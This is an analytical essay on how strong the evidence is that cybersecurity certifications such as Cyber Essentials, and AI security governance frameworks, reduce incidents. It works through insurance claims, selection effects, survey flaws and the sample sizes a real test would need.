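According to Anne W, the 92 percent figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. The policy covers up to £25,000 and is open to British organizations that have a turnover below £20 million and certify their whole organization, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*. The data therefore probably provide little evidence about large companies.

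The comparison group is harder to identify. For the earlier 80 percent figure, DSIT describes it as organizations that "have the same insurance policy" but no certificate. These organizations presumably bought the policy, since they couldn't have received it free with a certificate. A firm that pays for cyber insurance may do so because it expects to need it, and it is also more likely to remember that it has a policy. Some certified firms told DSIT's evaluators that they already had better cover elsewhere, and they might claim on that instead. These differences would lower certified firms' claims relative to the comparison group even if certification prevented no attacks.

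Neither Clark nor Anne W explains whether the 92 percent uses the same comparison, or how many claims it is based on. The figure rose from 60 to 92 percent in two years while the five controls stayed the same, and a small number of claims could explain the rise. If certified firms would have made 25 claims at the uncertified rate, ten actual claims would be a 60 percent reduction and two would be a 92 percent reduction. Changes in the policy, the comparison group or the detailed requirements could also explain the rise.

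The government can't check the 92 percent figure against its own records. Narayan (2025) acknowledged in *Cybercrime*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the government knows which organizations are certified but not whether they reported an incident. In the same answer, Narayan cited the figure as grounds for confidence in the controls.

Clark also said that organizations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. IASME gives the example of St James's Place, a wealth manager that requires Plus across its network of partner firms and reported about 80 percent fewer incidents. But in the survey DSIT published on the day of the speech, only 8 percent of certified organizations had noticed such a reduction since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers. Another 35 percent had noticed none, and 57 percent found it too hard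 to tell.

### Selection in numbers

A certificate that does nothing could still produce a large difference in claims. Suppose careful firms have a 1 percent chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 10 percent chance. Careful firms are also more likely to seek the certificate, so 90 percent of certified firms are careful, compared with 30 percent of uncertified ones. The claim rates are

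certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

uncertified: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%

Certified firms claim 74 percent less often, even though getting certified would not change any firm's risk.

With these claim rates, selection alone could produce at most a 90 percent difference, and only if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless. But with the original mix of firms, a certificate that cut each firm's risk by 69 percent would produce the 92 percent difference, because 1.9 × 0.31 / 7.3 is about 0.08. So the government's figure could be correct even if certification reduces a firm's risk by much less than 92 percent.

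DSIT's survey offers some hints about how strong the selection is. Certified organizations rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, while organizations that had never been certified rated theirs at 3.7. DSIT takes this as a sign that the scheme makes its users more aware of risk, but worried organizations may also be more likely to join. On the other hand, 35 percent of users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. These firms didn't volunteer out of caution, so they may be less unusual than the example assumes. (Muncaster reports the government as saying that no organization sought a certificate in the past year because a customer asked. That is hard to square with the survey, unless government buyers don't count as customers.)

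### What the 2024 evaluation measured

DSIT hired the research firm Pye Tait Consulting to evaluate the scheme's impact. Pye Tait compared 606 current and former certificate holders with 516 organizations that had never held a certificate. It had considered surveying organizations before certification and again at least a year later, which would have controlled for many of the fixed differences between careful and careless firms, but it chose the quicker design.

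The evaluators did not use the number of successful attacks as a measure because attacks may be infrequent and organizations may be reluctant to disclose them. These are real difficulties, but without that measure the evaluation provides little evidence on whether the scheme prevents breaches. It mostly reports opinions. For example, 82 percent of users were confident that the controls had improved their protection, and 85 percent said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks.

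Organizations in the comparison group, which had never been certified, reported similarly high understanding and confidence. The evaluators suspected that these organizations were overconfident, partly because certified ones said in interviews that the process had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. That explanation is reasonable, but if confidence is unreliable among uncertified organizations, it is also weak evidence that certified ones are protected.

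The samples have problems too. The scheme's certification bodies distributed much of the user survey, so organizations on good terms with their assessor may have been more likely to answer. Only 6 percent of the uncertified organizations that interviewers telephoned took part. The evaluators weighted the uncertified group to resemble the users in size and location, but they did not match individual organizations on any indicator of how careful they were.

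### 137 vulnerabilities and four model firms

For technical evidence, DSIT relied on two studies by Such and colleagues. The later one, *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does it work?* (2019), tested the Cyber Essentials controls on hypothetical companies. According to Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), the researchers constructed four companies and their networks, then drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand real ones. Of the 137 that could affect at least one of the companies, the controls mitigated 98.5 percent at least in part.

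DSIT describes the study as a survey of 20 small and medium-sized firms in four sectors. According to DSIT, the controls fully mitigated 69 percent of the vulnerabilities (about 95), partly mitigated 29 percent (about 40), and did not mitigate the remaining two. Partial mitigation might mean that an attack becomes harder or does less damage, so the 98.5 percent figure is not the share of attacks that the controls would stop.

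Woods and Seymour raise two objections to using the result as a measure of real protection. The researchers assumed that companies install patches promptly, but many do not. They also drew the vulnerabilities at random, while attackers choose those that gain them the most for their effort. Attackers only ever use about 5 percent of known vulnerabilities, which would be around seven of the 137. If the two unmitigated ones were among those seven, attackers would have a dependable way in despite the high score.

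The baseline also makes the scheme look more effective than it is. In the earlier study, from 2015, the controls mitigated 99 percent of the vulnerabilities, and none were mitigated without them. But companies without a certificate usually have some defenses. In a 2023 government survey, 20 percent of all businesses reported having technical controls in all five areas, far more than held the certificate. Finally, a test based on software vulnerabilities leaves out attacks that don't exploit them, such as a phone call that persuades an employee to pay a false invoice.

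Such and colleagues show that the five controls are relevant to most common vulnerabilities. Measuring how much the controls help requires data from companies that attackers target.

### Eighteen field studies

Woods and Seymour searched for studies that linked security measures to outcomes at real organizations. They found 18, 11 from industry and seven from universities. The outcomes included insurance claims, ransomware attacks and infected devices. Because the studies measured such different things, Woods and Seymour looked for security measures that consistently ranked high within each study instead of calculating an average effect.

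Attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach, such as open network ports and unneeded services, came first, and patching speed came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with a single unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 percent more likely to make a claim. Customers using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

Attack surface partly reflects the size of the business. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites on their servers. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. A company can't do much about its size, so attack surface's first-place ranking overstates what the company could achieve by closing ports.

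The insurance broker Marsh found the largest effect of a specific control by matching customers' answers on a security questionnaire to their claims. Customers that used "hardening techniques", which remove or lock down whatever a system doesn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim.

| Control in Marsh's data | Times less likely to claim |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 |
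| Monitoring laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Cybersecurity training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Marsh tested each control separately and did not adjust for the others. A company that hardens its systems probably also patches quickly and watches its network, so the 5.58 figure for hardening may include the effects of all three.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, had the weakest result of the 11 controls that Marsh tested. This is surprising because, in studies of individual accounts, Microsoft found that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99 percent, and Google found that using a device as the second proof stopped 94 percent of attacks that began with phishing.

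Woods and Seymour suggest that companies lose some of the benefit when they introduce MFA unevenly. An attacker who can't get into 990 protected accounts may get into one of the ten that the company forgot. Marsh's customers may also be larger and face more skilled attackers, or Marsh's simple method may have produced a misleading result.

MFA also illustrates selection effects. Among ransomware victims, 69 percent of organizations with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. MFA doesn't restore lost files, so it has no obvious way to affect this choice. The difference more likely arose because organizations with MFA were better prepared in general.

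### How a control is implemented

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether the company has it. For example, nearly every company could truthfully say it installs patches, but patching speed measures how well administrators do that routine job. Woods and Seymour therefore think laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk.

Suppose a law requires MFA. One company turns it on for its five administrators and lets a login last indefinitely. Another requires it from all 500 employees every day. Both comply, but an attacker with a stolen password could break into the first much more easily. Under a stricter rule, such as one to patch every vulnerability within a fixed number of days, companies would put most of their effort into vulnerabilities that no attacker will ever use. Woods and Seymour prefer that governments help companies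 prioritize, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA does with its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

This argument is stronger against simple mandates than against mandates in general, because a rule can specify how to implement a control and an assessor can test the control, as happens for Cyber Essentials Plus. For instance, the family-court service Cafcass told DSIT's evaluators that it now installs security patches within 14 days.

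Marsh's data are also weaker evidence for the conclusion than they first appear. The 5.58 figure came from asking whether customers used hardening techniques at all, and a yes was strongly associated with fewer claims. Perhaps hardening is so tedious that only diligent companies say they do it. Insurers could then use the answer to choose customers, but a law requiring hardening might not make careless companies resemble diligent ones.

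Few of the 18 studies could separate cause from correlation, and many examined what researchers can see from outside, such as ports and web servers. Companies that sell security products and insurance produced most of the data. Woods and Seymour find it somewhat reassuring that the best-supported measures are routine maintenance, which is hard to sell.

### An Israeli directive as a natural experiment

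*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, tried to measure directly whether security controls caused Israeli companies to have fewer incidents. It used an official survey from 2020 and 2021, which 81 percent of companies answered because it was mandatory. Companies reported which of 20 security controls they had and whether they had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months.

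In an initial comparison, companies with six basic security controls, including strong passwords, prompt updates and MFA, were 9.5 percentage points more likely to report an incident than similar companies without all six. The likely reason is that companies buy security after an attack or because they are attractive targets. This selection effect runs in the opposite direction from the one in the Cyber Essentials example and can make a useful control look harmful. Earlier research on American hospitals had the same problem. One study found more breaches at hospitals that invested more in security, while another looked at investments made before any breach and found fewer breaches afterwards.

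To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that leads some companies to adopt more controls but is otherwise unrelated to whether they suffer incidents. A lottery for free security software would be ideal because winners and losers would be alike on average, so any later difference in incidents would have to come from the software. If winning made companies 20 percentage points more likely to use the software and 4 points less likely to have an incident, the software would have prevented incidents at 4 out of every 20 companies that used it only because they won.

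There was no lottery in Israel, but in 2017 the government had issued a directive of more than 140 pages on cyber defense. The researchers took the 993 companies that knew about it and compared the 384 that said they had fully implemented it with the 609 that had done so partly or not at all. After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, full implementers were 15.4 points more likely to have all six basic controls. They were also about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. The estimated effect of the six controls is the ratio

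5.8 / 15.4 ≈ 0.38

or a reduction of 38 percentage points. For the companies most at risk, large ones with high revenue that use online sales and cloud services, this would lower the chance of an incident from 80 percent to 42 percent.

The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 22 points and a 95 percent interval from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The p-value is 0.09, so if the controls had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 9 percent of the time. Gandal and colleagues treat this as significant, though many researchers require a p-value below 0.05.

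The 38-point reduction also cannot apply to every company. For a small firm with none of the model's risk factors, the equation gives a 26 percent chance of an incident without the six controls and an impossible minus 12 percent with them. This happens because the equation models probability as a straight line, a common simplification that works better for probabilities near the middle of the range.

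The choice of instrument is a more serious weakness. Companies chose whether to implement the directive rather than being assigned to do so at random. Gandal and colleagues interpret implementation as a sign of vigilance and argue that vigilance affects incidents only through the controls a company adopts. But a vigilant company may also train its staff better, configure its systems more carefully or respond to warnings faster. The estimated effect of the controls would then include these other benefits of vigilance, which is the same selection effect that the method was meant to remove.

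Some of the 38-point drop for the six basic controls may come from other controls, because companies with all six had 18 of the 20 controls on average, while the others had 13. Gandal and colleagues also ran the analysis on the total number of controls. For the riskiest companies, having 18 controls instead of 13 lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 81 to 58 percent. This 23-point drop for a larger set of controls is smaller than the 38 points estimated for the six.

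The survey counted both successful attacks and attempted ones that a company had to handle, and only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported any harm. A company that blocks attacks automatically might have fewer to handle, while one with better monitoring might notice more. The researchers also acknowledge that some companies may have implemented the directive in response to an attack, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

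The difference of 5.8 points may be more useful than the 38 for judging frameworks, because it compares companies that fully implemented a government document with companies that knew about it but didn't fully implement it. Even if full implementation caused the entire difference, the benefit is modest for 140 pages of instructions, although companies that implemented only part of the document may have gained something too.

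### Controls and certificates

Most of this evidence concerns security controls rather than certification. Marsh, like Gandal and colleagues, asked companies what they did, not which certificates they held, and Such and colleagues assumed that the controls were in place. Only the insurance figure compares certified with uncertified organizations, and it can't separate the certificate's effect from the effects of the controls and the firms' own caution.

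A certificate can improve security if it leads a company to adopt controls it would otherwise have skipped, or if the assessor finds faults the company missed. The evidence that certification leads companies to adopt new controls is mixed. Cyber Essentials users told DSIT they would very probably have adopted the controls anyway, though the evaluators again suspected overconfidence. There is at least a clear example of an assessment finding missed faults. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, found that it already had about 90 percent of the basic requirements in place, but the outside assessment for Cyber Essentials Plus then uncovered things that "weren't quite right", which the company could fix.

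Organizations certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the broader standard, often don't meet all five Cyber Essentials controls, so a customer can't assume that they do. DSIT's evaluators surveyed 53 organizations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 percent said they met only some of the five controls. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 29 to 55 percent. An organization can also have good reasons for the gaps, since ISO/IEC 27001 lets it select controls based on its own risks.

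Gandal and colleagues summarize two studies of ISO/IEC 27001 itself. Toftegaard (2022) found mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that companies' share prices did worse than expected when they became compliant. That result reflects how investors viewed the news, perhaps including the cost of compliance, and does not measure breaches.

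A convincing study of SOC 2 or of HITRUST, a certificate common in American health care, would need to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones. The uncertified companies would have to run the same controls for the study to isolate the value of the certificate itself.

Cyber Essentials would be a good standard to test. Its insurer could compare claims by holders of the basic and Plus certificates, who are supposed to have the same five controls but undergo different checks. Plus holders may be more careful, however, so assigning certification at random would be a better test. The government now lets companies that have signed its Cyber Resilience Pledge refer suppliers for free certification. The government could offer this to a randomly chosen half of eligible suppliers, give both halves the same insurance and compare their claims.

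Such a trial would be small for a scheme that issues more than 46,000 basic certificates a year. If 7.3 percent of uncertified firms made a claim each year, as in the earlier example, and certification halved that rate, about 600 firms in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 1 percent made a claim, each group would need about 4,700 firms.

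## What evidence exists on AI security frameworks and AI incidents

Researchers who study older security controls can at least use insurance claims and incident surveys. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI incidents at companies that use an AI security framework and at similar companies that don't. Nobody appears to have tested a group of live applications before and after their owners adopted a specific list of controls, either. The closest evidence comes from four surveys, which link some aspect of AI governance to confidence, controls, breach costs or respondents' impression that incidents have fallen.

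### Governance as a predictor of readiness

The boldest claim is the title of a Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) press release, *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). The release describes a survey that Google paid for and helped write. The CSA collected 300 responses from IT and security professionals in summer 2025 and analyzed them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025) measured governance by asking respondents about their organization's AI policies. Twenty-six percent said their organization had comprehensive policies, and another 64 percent said it had some guidelines or was still developing them. The survey measured "readiness" using the same respondents' answers to other questions.

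| Answer | Comprehensive policies | Partial guidelines | Policies in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adoption of AI agents | 46% | 25% | 12% |
| Have tested AI for security work | 70% | 43% | 39% |
| Use AI agents for cybersecurity | 40% | 11% | 10% |
| Train staff on AI tools | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| Confident in protecting AI systems | 48% | 23% | 16% |

Chance is unlikely to explain such large and consistent differences, even though only about 78 people reported comprehensive policies. But no row in the table measures a security outcome. The first three rows measure how much a company uses AI, and a company that gives agents access to its e-mail and payments early has more for an attacker to exploit. Training may or may not prevent incidents.

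Confidence is an indirect measure of security because it depends on the respondent as well as the company. Suppose that all companies are equally secure and that respondents are split evenly between optimists and pessimists. Forty percent of optimists call their policies comprehensive and 50 percent are confident, while 10 percent of pessimists give each answer. If the two answers are unrelated within each group, 42 percent of people with "comprehensive" policies will be confident, compared with 26 percent of the rest. The survey would show a clear link between governance and confidence even though the companies were equally secure.

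Calling governance the strongest predictor also requires comparing it with other predictors, such as company size or security budget, and the press release gives no such comparison. The CSA calls governance the "strongest predictor" in the release but "one of the strongest predictors" in a blog post published the same day. Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025) also uses the weaker word "correlate". Company size is a plausible rival predictor. The CSA's Hillary Baron said in an interview, Techstrong TV's *AI Security*, that many respondents worked at organizations with fewer than 5,000 employees and many others at ones with more than 10,000. She also said that the respondents were primarily the CSA's own audience and that technology was the main industry.

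The CSA recommends that companies adopt a framework such as its own AI Controls Matrix or Google's Secure AI Framework. Both survey partners therefore had a framework to promote. The published figures compare respondents by level of policy, not by use of either framework, so they don't support this recommendation. The CSA also advises companies to track AI incidents. If it had asked respondents for their number of incidents, it could have compared incidents across the three levels of policy.

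The survey's published results do not show that governance improves security, because they contain no evidence on whether companies wrote their policies before they became "ready" or whether ready companies suffer fewer incidents than otherwise similar ones.

### Companies without an accountable owner

In the AI Security Decisions Report, a survey by Zeltser and Yu, one in eight respondents said their organization had not yet established who was accountable for AI security decisions. According to Zeltser, these respondents were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose chief information security officer (CISO) was accountable.

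Only about 40 of the just over 300 respondents are in the group without an owner. If 30 percent of that group had no dedicated control, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the true ratio could be much larger or smaller than two.

Zeltser infers that many of these organizations probably haven't deliberately decided how to secure AI. Some may hardly use AI and so have needed neither an owner nor a control. Others may rely on general-purpose security tools, the most common answer in the same survey.

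Other surveys give different figures for how many companies have no owner for AI governance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 5 percent had no business function primarily responsible for it. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 514 CISOs, which found that 15 to 19 percent of companies, depending on size, had no single accountable executive. The two measures differ because a department can be responsible for governance without any one executive being accountable for it.

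Zeltser and Yu's finding would show that appointing an owner affects controls if companies that appointed one then added controls faster than similar companies that didn't. Showing an effect on security would also require evidence that the added controls prevented incidents.

### IBM's figures on breached companies

IBM's yearly breach study appears to show a much stronger link. The Ponemon Institute interviewed people at 602 companies that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, 21 percent had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13 percent a year earlier. Of the companies with an AI-related breach, 92 percent lacked proper AI access controls. Only 40 percent of all 602 companies applied access controls to their AI models and data.

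At face value, about 116 of the 126 companies with an AI incident lacked access controls and 10 had them. In the whole sample, about 361 lacked them and 241 had them. The rates of AI incidents would then be

without access controls: 116 / 361 ≈ 32%

with access controls: 10 / 241 ≈ 4%

This eightfold difference depends on equating "proper" access controls with any access controls. A company with weak controls could count as having controls in the 40 percent figure and as lacking proper ones in the 92 percent figure. If only 8 percent of the whole sample had proper controls, companies with and without them would have the same incident rate. People may also judge their controls more harshly after an attacker has got past them.

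Every company in the study had a breach, so those without an AI incident had some other kind of breach. To show that access controls prevent AI incidents, Ponemon would have to record the controls at a broader group of companies, apply one standard to all of them, and then track which ones have incidents.

IBM nevertheless describes the link as causal. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* quotes it as saying that the lack of access controls led to "expanded attack paths, higher financial impact" and incidents that required no sophisticated attacker. The explanation is plausible, but IBM has a commercial interest in it because it sells identity and access products.

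Joos (2026) reports an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for those without it. Companies with identity and access management had breaches that cost about $226,000 less than average, although IBM looked at each factor in isolation. These averages leave out the breaches that a control prevented. For example, if a group of companies would have nine breaches costing $1 million each and one costing $11 million, a control that prevents the nine small ones cuts the total from $20 million to $11 million but raises the average from $2 million to $11 million.

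The share of breached companies with a finished AI governance policy fell from 37 to 32 percent while AI incidents rose, but this yearly trend is weak evidence too, because Ponemon studied different companies each year. Emerging Europe notes that Ponemon also chose the companies by judgment and did not test whether those that declined to take part were different.

### Policies credited with fewer incidents

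In the AI Index survey, 25 percent of organizations said that their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Part of this increase came from more organizations having policies, as the share without any fell from 24 to 11 percent. Among organizations with policies, the share that said the policies had reduced incidents rose from about 22 to 28 percent.

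However, only 8 percent of organizations reported any AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025 surveys' figures, so far fewer than 25 percent had a recent incident count that could fall. Some respondents may have been thinking of minor mishaps that don't meet the survey's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. Others may have been estimating how many incidents they would have had without a policy, which is very hard to know. Many respondents were responsible for AI governance and had reason to think well of their own work.

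Among organizations that had AI incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent. Stanford HAI presents this as an increase in incidents, but the percentages are consistent with a group of only 38 organizations in 2025, 19 of which had three to five incidents. Growing use of AI could also produce more incidents even if the policies worked. The 25 percent figure would show an effect only if respondents had counted incidents the same way before and after adopting a policy and had ruled out other causes, such as a better model.

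### Different counts of AI incidents

Survey estimates of how common AI incidents are vary widely, partly because there is no agreed definition of an incident. The AI Index figure is 8 percent. In a CSA survey reported by Business Wire, 47 percent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. In a CSA survey of financial companies, also reported by Business Wire, 20 percent knew they had had AI security incidents and another 21 percent were unsure, so the true rate could be as high as 41 percent.

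Public databases don't establish whether AI security frameworks reduce incidents. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in many languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone. Both depend heavily on publicity, and they cover much more than security. For example, the AI Index cites a series of romance scams that used deepfake videos of a Chinese actor, which no company could have prevented by securing its own chatbot.

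Companies have no general duty to report AI incidents. If a company's support chatbot leaked ten customers' records, data-protection law might require the company to tell a regulator, but the public might never learn that a prompt injection caused the leak.

Nobody knows how many AI systems are in use, so incident counts can't show whether incidents per system are rising or falling. The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55 percent in 2025. Incidents per system fell by about 22 percent if the number of systems in use doubled that year, but rose by 55 percent if it stayed the same.

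Better monitoring can make a useful framework look harmful. Suppose a framework cuts the share of companies with an incident from 5 to 3.5 percent, but its users notice 90 percent of their incidents while other companies notice only 60 percent. The users will report a rate of 3.15 percent and the others 3 percent.

### Insurance claims

Insurers have a financial reason to investigate losses, but they have little data on AI so far. Resilience, which sells cyber insurance mainly to mid-size and large companies, found no losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of AI agents in the first half of 2026. Its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) attributes 85.3 percent of losses to social engineering, which means tricking people. Attackers increasingly use AI to make these tricks more convincing. In one case, a finance chief wired money on instructions from the cloned voices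 of the chief executive and a lawyer in an online meeting. Resilience helped recover all the money.

Resilience's findings are hard to reconcile with IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, which puts the average cost of a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million. The two studies cover different companies and mostly different months. IBM's costs are estimates from interviews, while Resilience counts losses on its policies and may therefore miss small losses that customers bear themselves. The IBM average also probably comes from at most a few dozen companies, since even the most common types of AI incident each made up only 27 percent of the total.

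Other insurers may be missing AI losses in their records. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" in which AI's involvement is difficult or impossible to prove. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses, but insurers may record some AI losses under categories such as cyber or product liability. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) adds that most insurers are not yet set up to track claims caused by AI. Allianz sells cover for such risks, so it has an interest in people believing they are larger than they look, but its account of the records is credible.

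None of these insurers compares customers that use an AI framework with customers that don't. They could start by asking customers about frameworks when they buy a policy and recording AI's role in each later claim. The broker Marsh similarly matched security questionnaires to claims to study older controls.

### The number of companies a real test needs

Suppose 5 percent of companies suffer an AI incident each year and a framework cuts this to 3.5 percent, a reduction of nearly a third. A study should have a good chance of detecting this. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of that size, and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of companies needed in each group is approximately

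n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. With the numbers above,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0338) / 0.015² ≈ 2,800

or 5,600 companies in total. The surveys by the CSA, Zeltser and Yu, and IBM had between 300 and about 600 respondents or companies. Divided evenly into users and non-users, 300 companies would have about a 10 percent chance of detecting the difference, and 600 would have about 15 percent. With 600, the framework would have to cut incidents from 5 percent to about 1 percent for the study to reach 80 percent power.

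The required number depends heavily on what counts as an incident. The table assumes that the framework always prevents 30 percent of incidents.

| Yearly rate without the framework | Rate with it | Companies needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 14,700 |
| 5% | 3.5% | 2,800 |
| 8% | 5.6% | 1,700 |
| 20% | 14% | 610 |
| 47% | 33% | 185 |

If 47 percent of companies have an incident each year, as in the CSA's survey on AI agents, a study with 370 companies would be large enough. But a definition of "incident" that broad probably includes many minor ones, and a framework that prevents those may not prevent the serious ones. A larger sample also doesn't remove the selection effect, so a study of 5,600 companies that chose for themselves whether to adopt a framework could produce a precise but biased estimate.

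Researchers could run an experiment instead of waiting for incidents. They could randomly assign half of the participating development teams to use a control list, let the others work as before, and have outside testers try the same kinds of attack on every application. If the attack success rate varies between applications with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting an average drop of 10 points would take only about 63 applications per group.

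In Farinha's experiment, a coding agent wrote safer code when given a set of security requirements. But the experiment tested newly written code, so it doesn't show whether a company that adopts a framework will limit its chatbot's permissions and keep them limited.
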